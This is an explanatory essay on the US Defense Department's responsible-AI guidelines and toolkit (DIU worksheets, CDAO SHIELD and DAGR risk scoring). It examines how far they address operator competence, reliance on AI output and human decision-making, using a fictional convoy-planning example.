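# Responsible AI Toolkits and Guidelines in Defense: What They Ask About Operators, Reliance and Human Decisions

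## The documents and the people they address

Responsible AI is the US Department of Defense's term for designing, developing, fielding and using artificial intelligence (AI) systems that are meant to be lawful, ethical and trustworthy. The Department, also called the Department of War since 2025, has published two main sets of checklists for doing this. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) issued its Responsible AI Guidelines in 2021, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) followed with the Responsible AI Toolkit in 2023. Each contains questions and instructions for teams planning, building or buying an AI system.

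Suppose a staff officer planning a supply run gets a recommendation from such a system: send the convoy by the northern road. The company that built the system worked through a responsible-AI checklist. The checklist may have required the officer to learn beforehand when the system's advice tends to be wrong, compare the advice with the day's patrol reports, or record her reasons for following it. Or it may have required nothing of her and a great deal of the engineers who prepared the map data. The same possibilities exist for systems whose mistakes do more harm than delaying a convoy. The Department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Automatic target recognition was among the uses the auditors examined.

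### The five principles

Both sets of checklists rest on five ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had spent 15 months developing them, and they cover combat and noncombat uses alike, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. In short form they are:

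- Responsible: personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the Department takes deliberate steps to keep unintended bias to a minimum.
- Traceable: "relevant personnel" have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with the help of transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.
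- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and the Department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them for as long as the system lives.
- Governable: engineers design systems to do their intended job, to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to allow a shutdown if they misbehave.

Only "Responsible" and "Traceable" mention people. "Responsible" applies to everyone in the Department, including the staff officer, who must exercise judgment and care with the recommendation and remains responsible for how she uses it. The principle doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate or what care consists of. "Traceable" entitles her to an appropriate understanding of the system if she counts as relevant personnel. The other three principles describe duties of the Department or properties of the machine. "Governable" comes closest to describing an operator's task, since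 somebody has to switch off the errant system, but the text doesn't specify who. In a 2022 paper, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University interpreted the principle as requiring that the system's operator be able to switch it off.

The wording about people changed on the way to adoption. In the version that the Board approved in October 2019, which the Department of Defense reported at the time, traceability meant that "technical experts" understood the system. The change to "relevant personnel" opened the principle to operators without naming them. "Responsible" lost something in the same revision. The Board wanted human beings to remain responsible for the outcomes of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use, and the adopted text drops the outcomes. If the northern road leads into an ambush, the principle makes the officer responsible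 for having used the system, and is silent on the ambush. (Her ordinary duties under military law do not depend on the AI principles.)

### From principles to checklists

A project team given a one-sentence principle still has most of the work to do. Jared Dunnmon, technical director for AI at DIU, and Carol Smith of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out in Emerj that the principles "do not prescribe a methodology or offer concrete directions". CSET also judged them insufficient for carrying responsible AI from development through acquisition to operations, because people in different jobs need terms that fit their tasks. Engineers and program managers need terms that each cover a single concept, so they can trade off properties against each other and write contracts. Operators need terms that help them learn what a new system can and cannot do and control its risks in battle orders.

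DIU was the first to act. C4ISRNET's *Defense Innovation Unit publishes ethical AI guidelines* (2021) explains that the Department set up the unit in 2015 to help its organizations use commercial innovation. The unit does this largely by awarding prototype contracts to companies. In March 2020, a month after the principles came out, it began working out how to apply them to its own projects, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. DIU published the Guidelines on November 15, 2021, with worksheets for planning, development and deployment.

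According to Vergun's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*, the Guidelines were intended for AI companies, Department stakeholders and program managers to use in DIU's own programs. Dunnmon told Federal News Network that he hoped others would adopt them too. Dunnmon and Smith wrote that the Guidelines were to meet a need in the "technology development and acquisition workforce", which does not include an operator such as a staff officer routing a convoy, though an operator could perhaps count as a Department stakeholder.

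Department-wide policy developed separately. In May 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the five principles in a memorandum and set six priority areas, called tenets, for acting on them. She then signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which the Department made public on June 22, 2022 with CDAO's *Department’s Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022). The strategy divided the tenets into 64 "lines of effort", which are tasks assigned to specific offices. One purpose of these tasks was to develop tools, processes and resources for applying the principles at each stage of an AI system's life. The CDAO, which had just succeeded the Department's earlier AI office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, led the work. It reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until a reorganization in August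 2025.

The CDAO's announcement of November 14, 2023, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), describes the toolkit as a "key deliverable" of the strategy and as a voluntary process. The CDAO's slides, *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*, list the DIU Guidelines and worksheets among the materials that the toolkit incorporates. A second version, for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), followed in December 2024.

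*DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (Smith, 2022) sets out six tenets: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, the responsible AI ecosystem, and the workforce. Education and training for warfighters come under warfighter trust, whose goal is for operators to become familiar and proficient enough with AI to have justified confidence in it. Tool development comes under the ecosystem tenet. A toolkit with little about training therefore would not prove that the Department had forgotten it, but a project team with only the toolkit would still have to get its training standard from somewhere else.

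### Who answers a lifecycle checklist

A lifecycle checklist follows a system from the first idea through design, development and testing to daily use, with a group of questions for each stage. The project team answers them over months or years and keeps the answers, so that a later reviewer can see what the team considered and when. Much of this work happens before any officer uses the finished system.

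The guide to the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* gives an example of putting a principle into practice. A team building software to detect and track objects wants to satisfy the principle "Governable". The guide directs the team to tools for "competence estimation", which measure how uncertain the system is about a case and whether the case lies outside the range of its training data. These tools give engineers something concrete to install and test, but they assess the machine's competence, and the example does not cover what the officer should do when the software reports a doubtful case.

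The guide also describes how a formal program runs. Future users identify a need in their work and set operational requirements. Other officials translate these into functional requirements and then into performance specifications. A program manager oversees the purchase, and developers, including data engineers, model builders and interface designers, make the system. The operator, or end user, uses the fielded system in military work, like the staff officer with her convoy. The commander is the officer who is accountable for a particular use of the system.

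In a small team building a system for its own use, one person may be the developer, program manager and operator, and will know the system's weak points from building it. On a large program, the operator may never meet the developers, in which case she knows only what someone decided to tell her about the weak points.

### Specifications and prompts

Whether the officer uses the route planner well depends on her competence, on her reliance on its output, and on how she or her commander reaches the decision. A checklist may cover only one of these.

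Competence is the demonstrated ability to use a system correctly, including recognizing and handling its errors. Attending a course does not demonstrate it. The officer demonstrates competence with the planner if she notices, in a test, that it has routed the convoy over a bridge that no longer exists.

Reliance is how an operator acts on a system's output, whether by accepting, checking or overriding it. Trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always match reliance. An officer who distrusts the planner may still follow it because she has only four minutes to decide. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. A well-known cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion over other evidence or one's own judgment.

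The human decision is the choice of what to do, and the system's output is one consideration among several. Even with a perfect ranking of routes, someone has to decide whether the convoy should leave tonight. That person needs the authority to say no, and the time and information to weigh the ranking against the weather, the drivers' fatigue and the need at the destination.

A document specifies one of these matters when it states what the person must know or do, how well or under what conditions, and who is answerable. A prompt raises the subject and leaves whoever fills in the form to decide the rest. The table applies this distinction to the convoy, using fictional rules and numbers.

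| Matter | Content | Threshold | Person answerable | A mere prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Spot routes that rest on outdated map data | Find nine of ten planted errors before planning a real convoy | The unit's training officer, who signs the result | "How will you train users?" |
| Reliance | Compare the top-ranked route with patrol reports | Every time the map data is more than 48 hours old | The staff officer on duty | "Have you considered over-reliance?" |
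| Human decision | Choose a route after seeing an alternative and the risks of both | No convoy leaves without a recorded choice | The commander | "Does a human make the final decision?" |

Real prompts look much like those in the last column. In its steps for planning user tests, the Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, from the first version of the toolkit, includes a question about possible sources of human error, followed by "How will operator performance be evaluated". This is a good question, and a conscientious team may design an excellent test in response, but a team could also answer it by writing "by questionnaire".

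The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) Guidelines require vendors, Department partners and program managers to address questions at each stage, but largely leave the people on the project to decide what counts as an acceptable answer. Because the questions are compulsory, they are easy to mistake for a specification. In VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021), a DIU spokesperson described the Guidelines as "highly prescriptive and rooted in action", which is fair in the sense that the questions must be addressed. But DIU's own review the following year counts a project as successful if it has identified and documented its issues, whether or not anyone has resolved them.

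The same checklist has to serve both supply planning and target recognition, and no single pass mark for operators would suit both. The Department of Defense's guide to the toolkit reasons similarly about performance measures and thresholds, saying that projects will sometimes have to define their own because they have the expertise in their field. This is a good reason not to set universal numbers, but a much weaker reason not to require every project to set a pass mark for its operators before fielding and have a named official approve it. Such a requirement would be more demanding than a prompt but less detailed than a full specification, and it would suit a convoy planner as well as a targeting system.

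## How the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets treat end users

The DIU Guidelines are 33 pages long, according to FedScoop's *DOD organizations plot implementation of ethical AI in new guidance*. In the planning phase, a team designs a system to solve a given problem, and in the development phase it writes and evaluates the code. In the deployment phase, according to MeriTalk, officials and contractors use the system to solve the problem in practice. The question that names end users belongs to the planning phase, before the system is built, although an operator such as the staff officer with her convoy first uses the system in deployment.

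DIU wrote the Guidelines with the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University. SEI researchers Carol Smith, a senior research scientist in human-machine interaction, and Alexandrea Van Deusen, a design researcher, contributed, according to the Software Engineering Institute (2022). Smith's slides on the institute's work list human-machine teaming and "critical oversight" under human-centered AI. So if the worksheets leave out questions about operators, it isn't because nobody involved had thought about the subject.

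### The questions, phase by phase

Dunnmon of DIU went through DIU's questions in *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice*, a Brookings Institution panel discussion from January 2022. He said DIU had tried to make them understandable to junior and senior people, with or without a technical background. The table lists the questions he gave and the part an end user could play in each. Only the question in the third row explicitly mentions end users, so the other entries in the last column are inferred from the subject of each question.

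| Phase | What the team must settle | The end user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The task, a quantitative measure of performance, and a benchmark | Her present performance may be the benchmark |
| Planning | Ownership, access, provenance and relevance of the data | None |
| Planning | Who the end users, stakeholders and responsible mission owners are | The team identifies her, and may consult her |
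| Planning | How likely and how serious the possible harms are | Possible victim, or possible cause |
| Planning | How to roll the system back, and how to find and correct errors | May notice the error |
| Development | How to prevent deliberate or accidental manipulation of data | None |
| Development | How to report on performance and monitor it after deployment | May supply reports |
| Development | Who has the power to make and certify changes | None, unless the team gives her that power |
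| Development | Arrangements for outside audit | None |
| Deployment | Repeated validation of the task and the data | May notice that conditions have changed |
| Deployment | Repeated assessment of harm | Possible victim, or possible cause |
| Deployment | Quality control and functional testing | May check outputs |

Dunnmon said each phase has about five questions but listed fewer for the last two phases, so this is only an outline of the forms. The worksheets also contain detailed commentary, which may include advice on users that the headline questions omit.

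The first planning question doesn't mention the operator, but to find a benchmark, the team has to learn how well people do the job today. Dunnmon reasoned that a mediocre system can be worth having where the present method is terrible, whereas a system has to be very good to improve on people who already do the task well. The convoy planner's team might compare its routes with the ones that staff officers choose from maps and patrol reports. That comparison would show whether the planner chooses better routes than the officers, but not how well officers choose routes with the planner's help, which is how they would actually use it.

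The team must next identify the end users, the stakeholders and the "responsible mission owners", who answer for the work the system supports. Dunnmon used slightly stronger wording with Federal News Network, saying that the team has made a "concentrated effort" to identify users and stakeholders. A list satisfies either wording, so the convoy planner's team could write "brigade logistics staff" and move on without speaking to any of them. A conscientious team would use the list to find these people and talk to them, but a team can identify users without learning what they need.

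Harms modeling means estimating the likelihood and magnitude of each harm the system might cause. The end user is one of many possible victims, and rarely the most likely one. A bad route, for example, endangers the truck drivers more than the officer who picked it. The officer's mistakes can also cause harm, so a careful team would include over-reliance among the causes it models. Dunnmon's version of the question leaves that decision to the team.

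The last planning question is about rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of the system when the current one fails. Dunnmon said that this is often easy with commercial tools but that government software doesn't always allow it. Someone has to notice the failure first, and with a route planner that may well be the officer, who knows from the morning's radio traffic that the recommended road is flooded.

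The development questions are stricter about naming people, though the people are mostly engineers, officials and auditors. The team must decide, for example, who has the power to change the system and certify the change. Our officer with the flooded road would need to know who that is. The question makes the team choose the person, and telling the officer is a further step that somebody has to think of. Much of the remaining effort goes into data. FedScoop found that many of the steps concern protecting data from attack or preventing bias, and quoted the report's warning that an algorithm trained on historical data may reproduce old biases about sex or race. (The CDAO's later toolkit has a question very like the one on manipulation, in the Department of Defense's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire*.)

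Planning and development are more or less linear, but deployment is a loop in which the team validates the task and the data, assesses harm and tests the functions. The team repeats these steps because no test before fielding can cover every situation the system will meet. Dunnmon told Federal News Network that a team has to keep checking whether the environment has changed so much that the assumptions behind the model no longer hold. For example, a new front line or a bad winter would invalidate a route planner's assumptions.

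All of these checks are on the system and its surroundings. A team could run them every week without learning that half its officers had stopped reading the patrol reports. That would also be a change in the environment, in a sense, and a serious one, because the planner's safety might have depended on those officers catching its mistakes. A team that counts operators as part of the system would look for this change, but the questions as Dunnmon listed them include no instruction to count operators that way.

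### What counts as an answer

Engineers at the company building the system do most of the writing on the worksheets. In its 2022 review, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) estimated that each worksheet takes two to six hours, varying widely with the project's risk. At DIU, a program manager runs the project with a technical expert, and a separate responsible-AI team of technical and ethics specialists supports them. Officials from the military organization that wants the system also take part, and an operator can join if that organization sends one.

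DIU wants written explanations detailed enough for its staff to judge. Some vendors at first sent answers so short that DIU could not tell whether the program complied. DIU then advised program managers to tell vendors in advance how much effort they expected and to provide examples. It said that questions about harms modeling and plans for mitigating errors may need long answers, and that the question about the choice of metrics should need only a short one. It did not say how long answers about identifying end users should be.

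A vendor does not have to hand over its source code. One company hesitated to explain how it checked for unintended bias because the explanation might reveal commercially valuable details of its algorithm. DIU asked instead for a description of the metrics the company used during training and deployment. It also promised to keep the company's answers confidential and to ask permission before sharing anything, unless the law required disclosure.

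The promise makes sense, since a company that fears exposure will write down as little as it can. But a worksheet that honestly describes likely errors contains much of what the staff officer needs to know about her planner, and under terms like these she has no automatic right to see it. Somebody would have to write a separate account for her, in language she uses and with the company's agreement.

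Emerj's *The DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines* describes the workflows as a map of questions and if-then scenarios. The most drastic outcome of a "no" answer is ending the project. According to FedScoop, the 2021 report states that some proposed national security systems "may have no route to responsible deployment" and that dropping one should be an acceptable outcome. Dunnmon gave a Brookings Institution audience a milder example, in which a team only thinks it knows where its data came from. Finding out for certain may cost so much that people choose another method or give the job to human analysts.

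A "no" on data can stop a project, because tracing the data takes money and may prove impossible. A team that answers "no" on end users can change the answer to "yes" just by writing down who those users are. The end-user question would be a stronger check if a "yes" required something that could fail, such as a test of those users.

### Two projects and their users

The 2021 report contains two case studies, one on health care and one titled "Countering Foreign Malign Influence". The vendor in the second was the software company Quantifind. According to Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department’s “Ethical Principles for AI”*, the project helps the Department's analysts use public and commercially available information to identify and track international criminals and their networks. At Brookings, Dunnmon described a program from the report without naming the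 company, and the details match those of Quantifind's project.

The system processes millions of documents and builds a knowledge graph, a kind of map whose points are people, places or organizations and whose lines are the relations between them. It may use hundreds of models to do this. Some find names, and the system must then determine whether the John Smith in one document is the John Smith in another. Others detect particular relations in a sentence, such as whether Bob has invested in Jane's company. An analyst can then follow the lines from Bob to his associates and their businesses instead of reading every document herself.

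Dunnmon applied the planning questions to this project. The analysts were the end users. The stakeholders included anyone a resulting investigation might affect, so the team had to consider the harm to a person whom the graph wrongly linked to a crime. To measure performance, Dunnmon suggested counting how many cases in a known set analysts found with the system's help, and how fast they found them.

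Dunnmon's proposed count is the best idea about operators in either case study, though it came up under the heading of metrics. It tests the analyst and the software together on cases with known answers, which is more useful than a question about identifying end users. It would come close to a test of competence if each analyst had to reach a minimum score, but Dunnmon didn't mention a minimum and proposed the count as a way of judging the system.

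It also doesn't detect over-reliance. An analyst who accepts every link in the graph will find many true cases and score well, even though she has also accepted the false links. To catch this, the team would have to plant some false links among the true ones and count how many she accepted.

The project did let the analyst check the graph's links. When the graph connects Bob to Jane's company, she can see the source document and decide whether to believe the connection. Dunnmon said that a system built on so many models would be very hard to deploy without this kind of check. The interface lets the end user verify outputs against evidence that doesn't depend on the software's confidence estimates.

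The document helps the analyst catch some errors more than others. If a model has misread a sentence, she can see that at once. If the system has merged two John Smiths, the document may be accurate but concern the wrong man, and she would need other records to find out. If the system missed a link, there is no document to show her. An analyst could learn all this in an afternoon's training, and would then know which links to look into further. Dunnmon described what the analyst can check, but not when she has to check or what she should do if she has forty links to review in a morning.

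Dunnmon also wanted a second checker, perhaps an auditor, whose job included regularly assessing the quality of the graph's output. This is useful because an analyst in the middle of an investigation sees only the part of the graph she is working on. But neither of them checks the analyst. The program had not yet reached deployment when Dunnmon spoke, so he had no results on how analysts behaved with the finished product.

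The lessons Quantifind reported from the exercise concern the models. One was to weigh the better performance of larger language models against the biases and irregularities they can introduce. Another was to keep measuring the performance of each model and of the system from end to end. The end-to-end measurement could include the analyst if the team treated her decision, rather than the output on her screen, as the system's endpoint.

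The health project involved Google, the optics company Jenoptik and the medical AI company Enlitic. DIU's work in this field led to a microscope for pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue for cancer and other disease. A camera captures the magnified view, and an augmented reality display adds the model's findings to it. According to DIU's later report, *Augmented Reality Microscope*, thirteen of these microscopes were in use in a second study with a variety of users and cases, and comments from pathologists with different backgrounds were helping to refine the models.

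Pathologists here serve as testers and advisers, a larger role than the planning question strictly requires. They provide information for the machine, but DIU's report on the microscope does not cover whether they learned where the models tend to fail. They have an advantage over most operators because they spent years learning to read slides without AI, so they can form their own opinion of the tissue and compare it with the model's output. The staff officer may have no such independent view of the roads that night. A form that relied on users' professional training would therefore work tolerably well in the hospital but badly in the supply office.

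### The 2022 review

In 2022 eleven technology companies with active Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) prototypes tried out the Guidelines. DIU sorted what it had learned into legal, procurement, technical and operational considerations. The operational considerations are about carrying out the review itself. They cover the number of experts a review takes, the need for a quick risk assessment to decide which projects deserve most attention, and the routines that companies use to run and update their models. They don't mention end users, their training or the design of their screens.

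DIU called for training Department personnel to audit AI systems, and noted that, to its knowledge, nobody in the defense enterprise had yet audited a deployed one. It also ran workshops where participants practiced using the worksheets on a fictional fleet of pizza delivery drones. These workshops teach people to lead a discussion about responsible AI rather than to operate a drone.

Two of the technical and operational findings also matter to operators. The first is that monitoring after deployment was weak. In many cases the Department had neither the people nor the tools to track a vendor's performance, so it depended on vendors to monitor themselves, and military customers rarely set aside money for the work. Dunnmon had called the deployment loop the most important part of the process, but in practice it had the least support. An operator may therefore be wrong to assume that someone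 else is monitoring the model, in which case her own checks matter more than the designers intended.

Vendors also often gave low priority to explainability, the techniques that help people understand why a model produced a given output. They found these tools complicated to build into their existing software, or lacked the staff to do it. Leaving them out may deprive operators of one of the few ways to tell a good recommendation from a bad one, though some explanations are of little use to a person in a hurry. Engineers and auditors use explainability tools too. DIU's answer was to find the tools and pay for them centrally, and it was already working with the Navy to buy some.

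DIU also found that companies with a solid grasp of responsible AI tended to perform better overall. This is weak evidence, because it covers only eleven companies and DIU published no figures. Well-run companies may also be good at both. DIU did not link the companies' performance to how well people used their products.

The lack of information about users is hard to interpret. Operators may have had no trouble with the prototypes, nobody may have asked them, or too few systems may have reached daily use for trouble to appear. The review drew on answers from vendors and program managers, who noticed what affected them: contracts, deadlines, staffing and trade secrets.

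### Whether the audience explains the gap

The Guidelines address vendors, program managers and military partners, which partly explains why operators have a small part in them. DIU aims to put a company under contract within 90 days of publishing a problem, and the prototype project then lasts one or two years. Dunnmon told the Brookings Institution audience that the Guidelines grew out of a question from companies that had read the five principles and wanted to know what they had to do. A software company can document its data and plan for rollback, but it cannot order a brigade to train its staff officers, and the training standard might fit better in other documents anyway.

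The explanation works less well for the military partners, who are also in the audience and whose organizations employ the operators. It does not fully cover the vendors either, since they design the interface and usually know better than anyone where the system fails. The worksheets could ask them, "What must users know to recognize the system's three most common errors, and how have you tested that they know it?" Vendors could answer the first half alone and the second with their military partner. The knowledge-graph team was already doing something close to this.

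Heather Roff, the main author of the Defense Innovation Board's work on the principles, suggested a different reason on the same panel. She praised DIU's work but pointed out that the field lacked good data on human cognition and on how often people fail with AI, as well as benchmarks for human-machine teams. Anyone writing a pass mark for operators in 2021 would have had little to base it on.

A project could still collect such data by testing its own operators, much as Dunnmon proposed for machine performance. He argued that a system that works 90 percent of the time may still be worth deploying, provided the team has found and documented the other 10 percent beforehand. In his example, the team measured the 90 percent itself, without needing an outside body to supply the figure, and the people in charge decided whether it was acceptable.

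Roff was also uneasy about what happens after a prototype succeeds. She said the commander who receives a new system is "ostensibly supposed to have the training" to know how and when to use it and what risks it carries. She thought this was a lot to assume, especially when the Department fields one prototype after another without working out how they fit together. She worried that buying could speed up while training and changes to people's workload lagged behind. Documentation alone would not solve this, because in her experience people don't read it very often.

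DIU's procedure could address this through the success criteria that the military partner sets for each prototype. If the vendor meets them, DIU can write a memo confirming that the experiment worked, and the memo authorizes the Department to buy the system at scale. A partner that wanted to know whether its staff officers could catch a bad route could make that one of the criteria. The vendor would then have to help prove that they could before the Department bought the system at scale.

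## How the Responsible AI Toolkit works, stage by stage

The CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit divides a project into seven stages, compared with three phases in DIU's worksheets. The toolkit's core is the SHIELD assessment, which contains questions and instructions for each stage. *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* (Brooks, 2024) describes a web application in which a team can work through the assessment, save its progress and export the result as a PDF.

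According to the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, the first version starts with "technological governance", and future versions will add resources for organizational governance and operational guidance. Advice for a staff officer on using her convoy planner would probably fall under operational guidance, so the first version can affect her only through the people who build and buy the planner.

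### Six activities and seven stages

SHIELD is an acronym for six kinds of activity. In the Department of Defense's guide to the toolkit, they are roughly these:

- Set Foundations: find the laws, policies and ethical frameworks that apply, and the harms and opportunities the project may bring.
- Hone Operationalizations: turn those findings into things the team can measure.
- Improve and Innovate: fix problems, and look for improvements beyond the minimum.
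- Evaluate Status: test the system against benchmarks.
- Log for Traceability: check the documentation and share lessons with other projects.
- Detect via Continuous Monitoring: watch the fielded system for declining performance, and the market for better technology.

The activities match the stages only loosely. For example, ideation and assessment both consist largely of honing. The table follows the Department of Defense's outline of the toolkit's first version, with details from its pages on ideation and assessment.

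| Stage | What the team does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reviews lessons from earlier projects, finds the relevant laws and policies, engages stakeholders, defines the use | A defined use case and a decision on whether to proceed |
| Ideation | Writes requirements, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities | Requirements, a risk assessment, a worksheet of statements of concern, a responsibilities questionnaire |
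| Assessment | Chooses measures, examines the data, decides whether AI suits the task | An updated data card (a summary of the data and its history) and an updated worksheet |
| Development or acquisition | Builds or buys the system and equips it for monitoring and assurance | Updated documentation |
| Testing | Tests robustness and resilience, revisits security | Updated documentation |
| Integration and deployment | Runs operational tests, trains users, prepares for incidents | Incident procedures, updated documentation, entries for managers' dashboards |
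| Use | Monitors, updates and retrains the system, plans its retirement | A record of lessons learned |

At intake, the convoy planner's team talks to stakeholders, who should include staff officers and truck drivers. The team also decides what the software is for, which might be supply convoys but not ambulances.

In ideation, the team follows the CDAO's *SHIELD Ideation* and writes requirements in three steps. It might start with an operational requirement that a staff officer can choose a passable road within ten minutes, at night and with poor communications. The functional requirement could then be that the software ranks routes using maps, weather and patrol reports, and the technical specification could be that it takes in a new patrol report within two minutes. Only the operational requirement mentions the officer. The CDAO wants requirements to cover all the situations and conditions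 the team expects. A careful team could include fatigue among those conditions and write a requirement for how the officer performs when tired, but a team could also complete all three steps without one.

The risk assessment comes next. The CDAO wants it to cover effects well beyond the operation itself, including those on society, the environment, political and economic structures, and allied nations. The team also considers what might happen if someone used the system for a purpose its designers never intended. For each risk, the team records whether to avoid, mitigate, transfer or accept it, and then estimates how much risk remains.

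The convoy team could avoid the risk of outdated maps by having the planner make no recommendation where it lacks recent data, or mitigate it by displaying the map's age. The display is cheaper, but it adds to the officer's job, since it helps only if she notices the date and knows what to do about it.

The CDAO does ask about such burdens. During ideation, the team plans how to measure whether its mitigations reduce cognitive load, dilemmas and moral injury (the lasting distress of having done or allowed something one believes to be wrong). The list of people to consider begins with operational users and commanders. The team's aims can conflict, because a compulsory check on every route may prevent accidents but also add to the officer's workload.

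### A statement of concern from start to finish

After assessing the risks, the team condenses them into statements of concern. Each is a note of one or two sentences about a risk, or about an opportunity worth pursuing, with an estimate of its impact and likelihood. The team keeps the same list for the rest of the project, and the Department of Defense's guide describes these statements as the thread that ties the toolkit together. A fictional one for the convoy planner might read:

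> The planner may recommend a road that outdated map data shows as open, and the staff officer may approve it without checking. This risk has an impact rating of "extreme" and a likelihood rating of "likely".

Another team might write only the first half, about the map data. That statement of concern would be equally acceptable, but it would lead to different work. The team has to propose mitigations for each statement, and the obvious one for old map data is to refresh it every night. A mitigation for the second half of the longer statement has to change what the officer does, such as a screen that shows her the latest patrol report before she can approve a route.

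The assessment stage covers measurement. The CDAO's *SHIELD Assessment* includes a question on whether all statements of concern and mitigations have suitable methods of assessment, with "benchmarks of success and failure". DIU's planning questions already called for a benchmark for the system's performance. The CDAO extends this to every risk the team has written down, which would include any risk that concerns operators.

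The question helps by covering the concern and the mitigation separately. The convoy team can measure the mitigation by counting how often officers open the patrol report. To measure the concern, it has to plant bad routes in an exercise and count how many the officers approve. If officers have learned to open the report and close it without reading, they could open it every time and still approve many bad routes, and a team that measured only the mitigation would not find out.

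The CDAO leaves each project to set its own benchmarks. If the team finds that it has not dealt with a concern sufficiently, it goes back to the intake and ideation activities.

Most of the assessment stage concerns data. The team checks how the data was collected and labeled, whether it is out of date, who can access it, and whether it represents the place where the system will work. A question about automation bias among operational users also appears here, under exploratory data analysis. The team also decides which kind of error matters more. For example, a planner can report an open road as blocked or a blocked road as open. Missing a blockage is more dangerous on any one night, but a planner tuned never to miss one will raise so many false alarms that officers may start ignoring it. The best setting therefore depends partly on how the officers react, which the team can't learn from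 the data.

The stage ends with a check on whether AI suits the task and whether it would achieve anything an ordinary tool could not. If the main problem is that patrol reports arrive late, a faster radio procedure might help the convoys more than a route planner.

The engineers then build the nightly refresh and the new screen, and test whether the planner still works with bad data and under other stresses. The exercise with planted errors fits naturally into integration and deployment, which includes operational testing and user training. If the officers do badly, the team can update the statement of concern and try something else, but by then the interface is finished and changing it takes more work than it would have during ideation.

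Under the Department of Defense's outline, the team monitors "the System and its Use, Context, and Ecosystem" once the system is in use. Including "Use" improves on DIU's deployment loop as Dunnmon described it. It gives the convoy team a reason to look at how officers behave. If officers have begun approving routes in two seconds, the team has reason to change the likelihood in its statement back to "likely". Brooks's diagram of the life cycle summarizes the use stage as "Trained end user monitors outputs", so the officer monitors outputs too. At the end, the team records its lessons for other projects, whose teams consult earlier lessons at intake.

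### How DAGR turns a risk into a number

"Likely" and "extreme" are terms from the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), the toolkit's method for scoring risks. The SHIELD assessment begins with a DAGR risk assessment, according to *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024).

Evaluators sort each risk into one of six categories: social, technological, operational, political, economic or sustainability. They then judge its probability and consequence. The probability bands in the CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* are very unlikely (up to about 20 percent), unlikely (21 to 50), likely (51 to 80) and very likely (81 and above). The consequence can be minor, modest, major or extreme, and evaluators must describe beforehand what each level means for their system. A table gives a score for each combination of probability and consequence.

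In the CDAO's example, a social risk that is likely and has an extreme consequence scores 12. The team chooses a mitigation that makes the event very unlikely but leaves the consequence extreme, which lowers the score to 4. These scores are consistent with multiplying a likelihood rank by a consequence rank, each from 1 to 4 (3 × 4 = 12 and 1 × 4 = 4). The evaluators then add up the scores in each category, so three technological risks scoring 1, 3 and 3 total 7.

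Someone has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. The CDAO's example sets three conditions: every risk scores below 6, there is no risk of human or environmental harm, and each category's sum is below 30. No convoy planner could meet the second condition, because a bad route can always get someone killed. The example in the generative AI version keeps only the two numerical conditions.

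Those two thresholds are quite permissive. An extreme consequence with a probability of up to 20 percent scores 4, so it passes. If an extreme consequence means losing a convoy, a project could have seven such risks in one category and still be under the limit, with a sum of 28. The probability bands also have no time period attached, so 20 percent could mean the chance of losing a convoy each night or over the system's lifetime. The CDAO offers these thresholds only as an example and makes the decision maker responsible for setting the real ones. A project that fails to meet its thresholds should escalate the decision to field the system. The CDAO also says that DAGR's questions are not go/no-go criteria.

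The arithmetic also covers AI systems that depend on one another. For example, the convoy planner might get its information about damaged bridges from another system that analyzes aerial photographs. The evaluators would estimate the strength of the dependency as a percentage, multiply each of the photo system's remaining category sums by it, and add the results to the planner's sums. With the CDAO's figures, a remaining social sum of 7 and an influence of 30 percent add 7 × 0.30 = 2.1 to the dependent system's social score, and an addition of 0.3 raises its economic sum from 4 to 4.3. If two systems influence each other, the evaluators do the calculation in both directions. The percentages can differ, as in the CDAO's example, which uses 30 percent one way and 70 percent the other.

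It makes sense to represent this, because errors do pass from one system to the next. But the percentage is an estimate, and 2.1 looks much more precise than the judgments it is based on.

### Where operator error enters the score

DAGR counts only dependencies between AI systems. An officer's reliance on the planner for her decision doesn't qualify, however strong it is, so the team has to enter her mistakes as a separate risk. They fit most naturally in the operational category, where the CDAO includes human-machine interaction and its feedback loop, along with reputational, legal and ethical matters. However, the guide's opening questions on operational factors are about authorization and resources, so a team that follows them may never consider the officer unless someone thinks to bring her up.

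A team that leaves out a risk gets a lower risk score than one that includes it. Any method that adds up the risks people have thought of has this weakness. It affects operator error more than most other risks, because the engineers who do much of the scoring may never have watched an officer at work.

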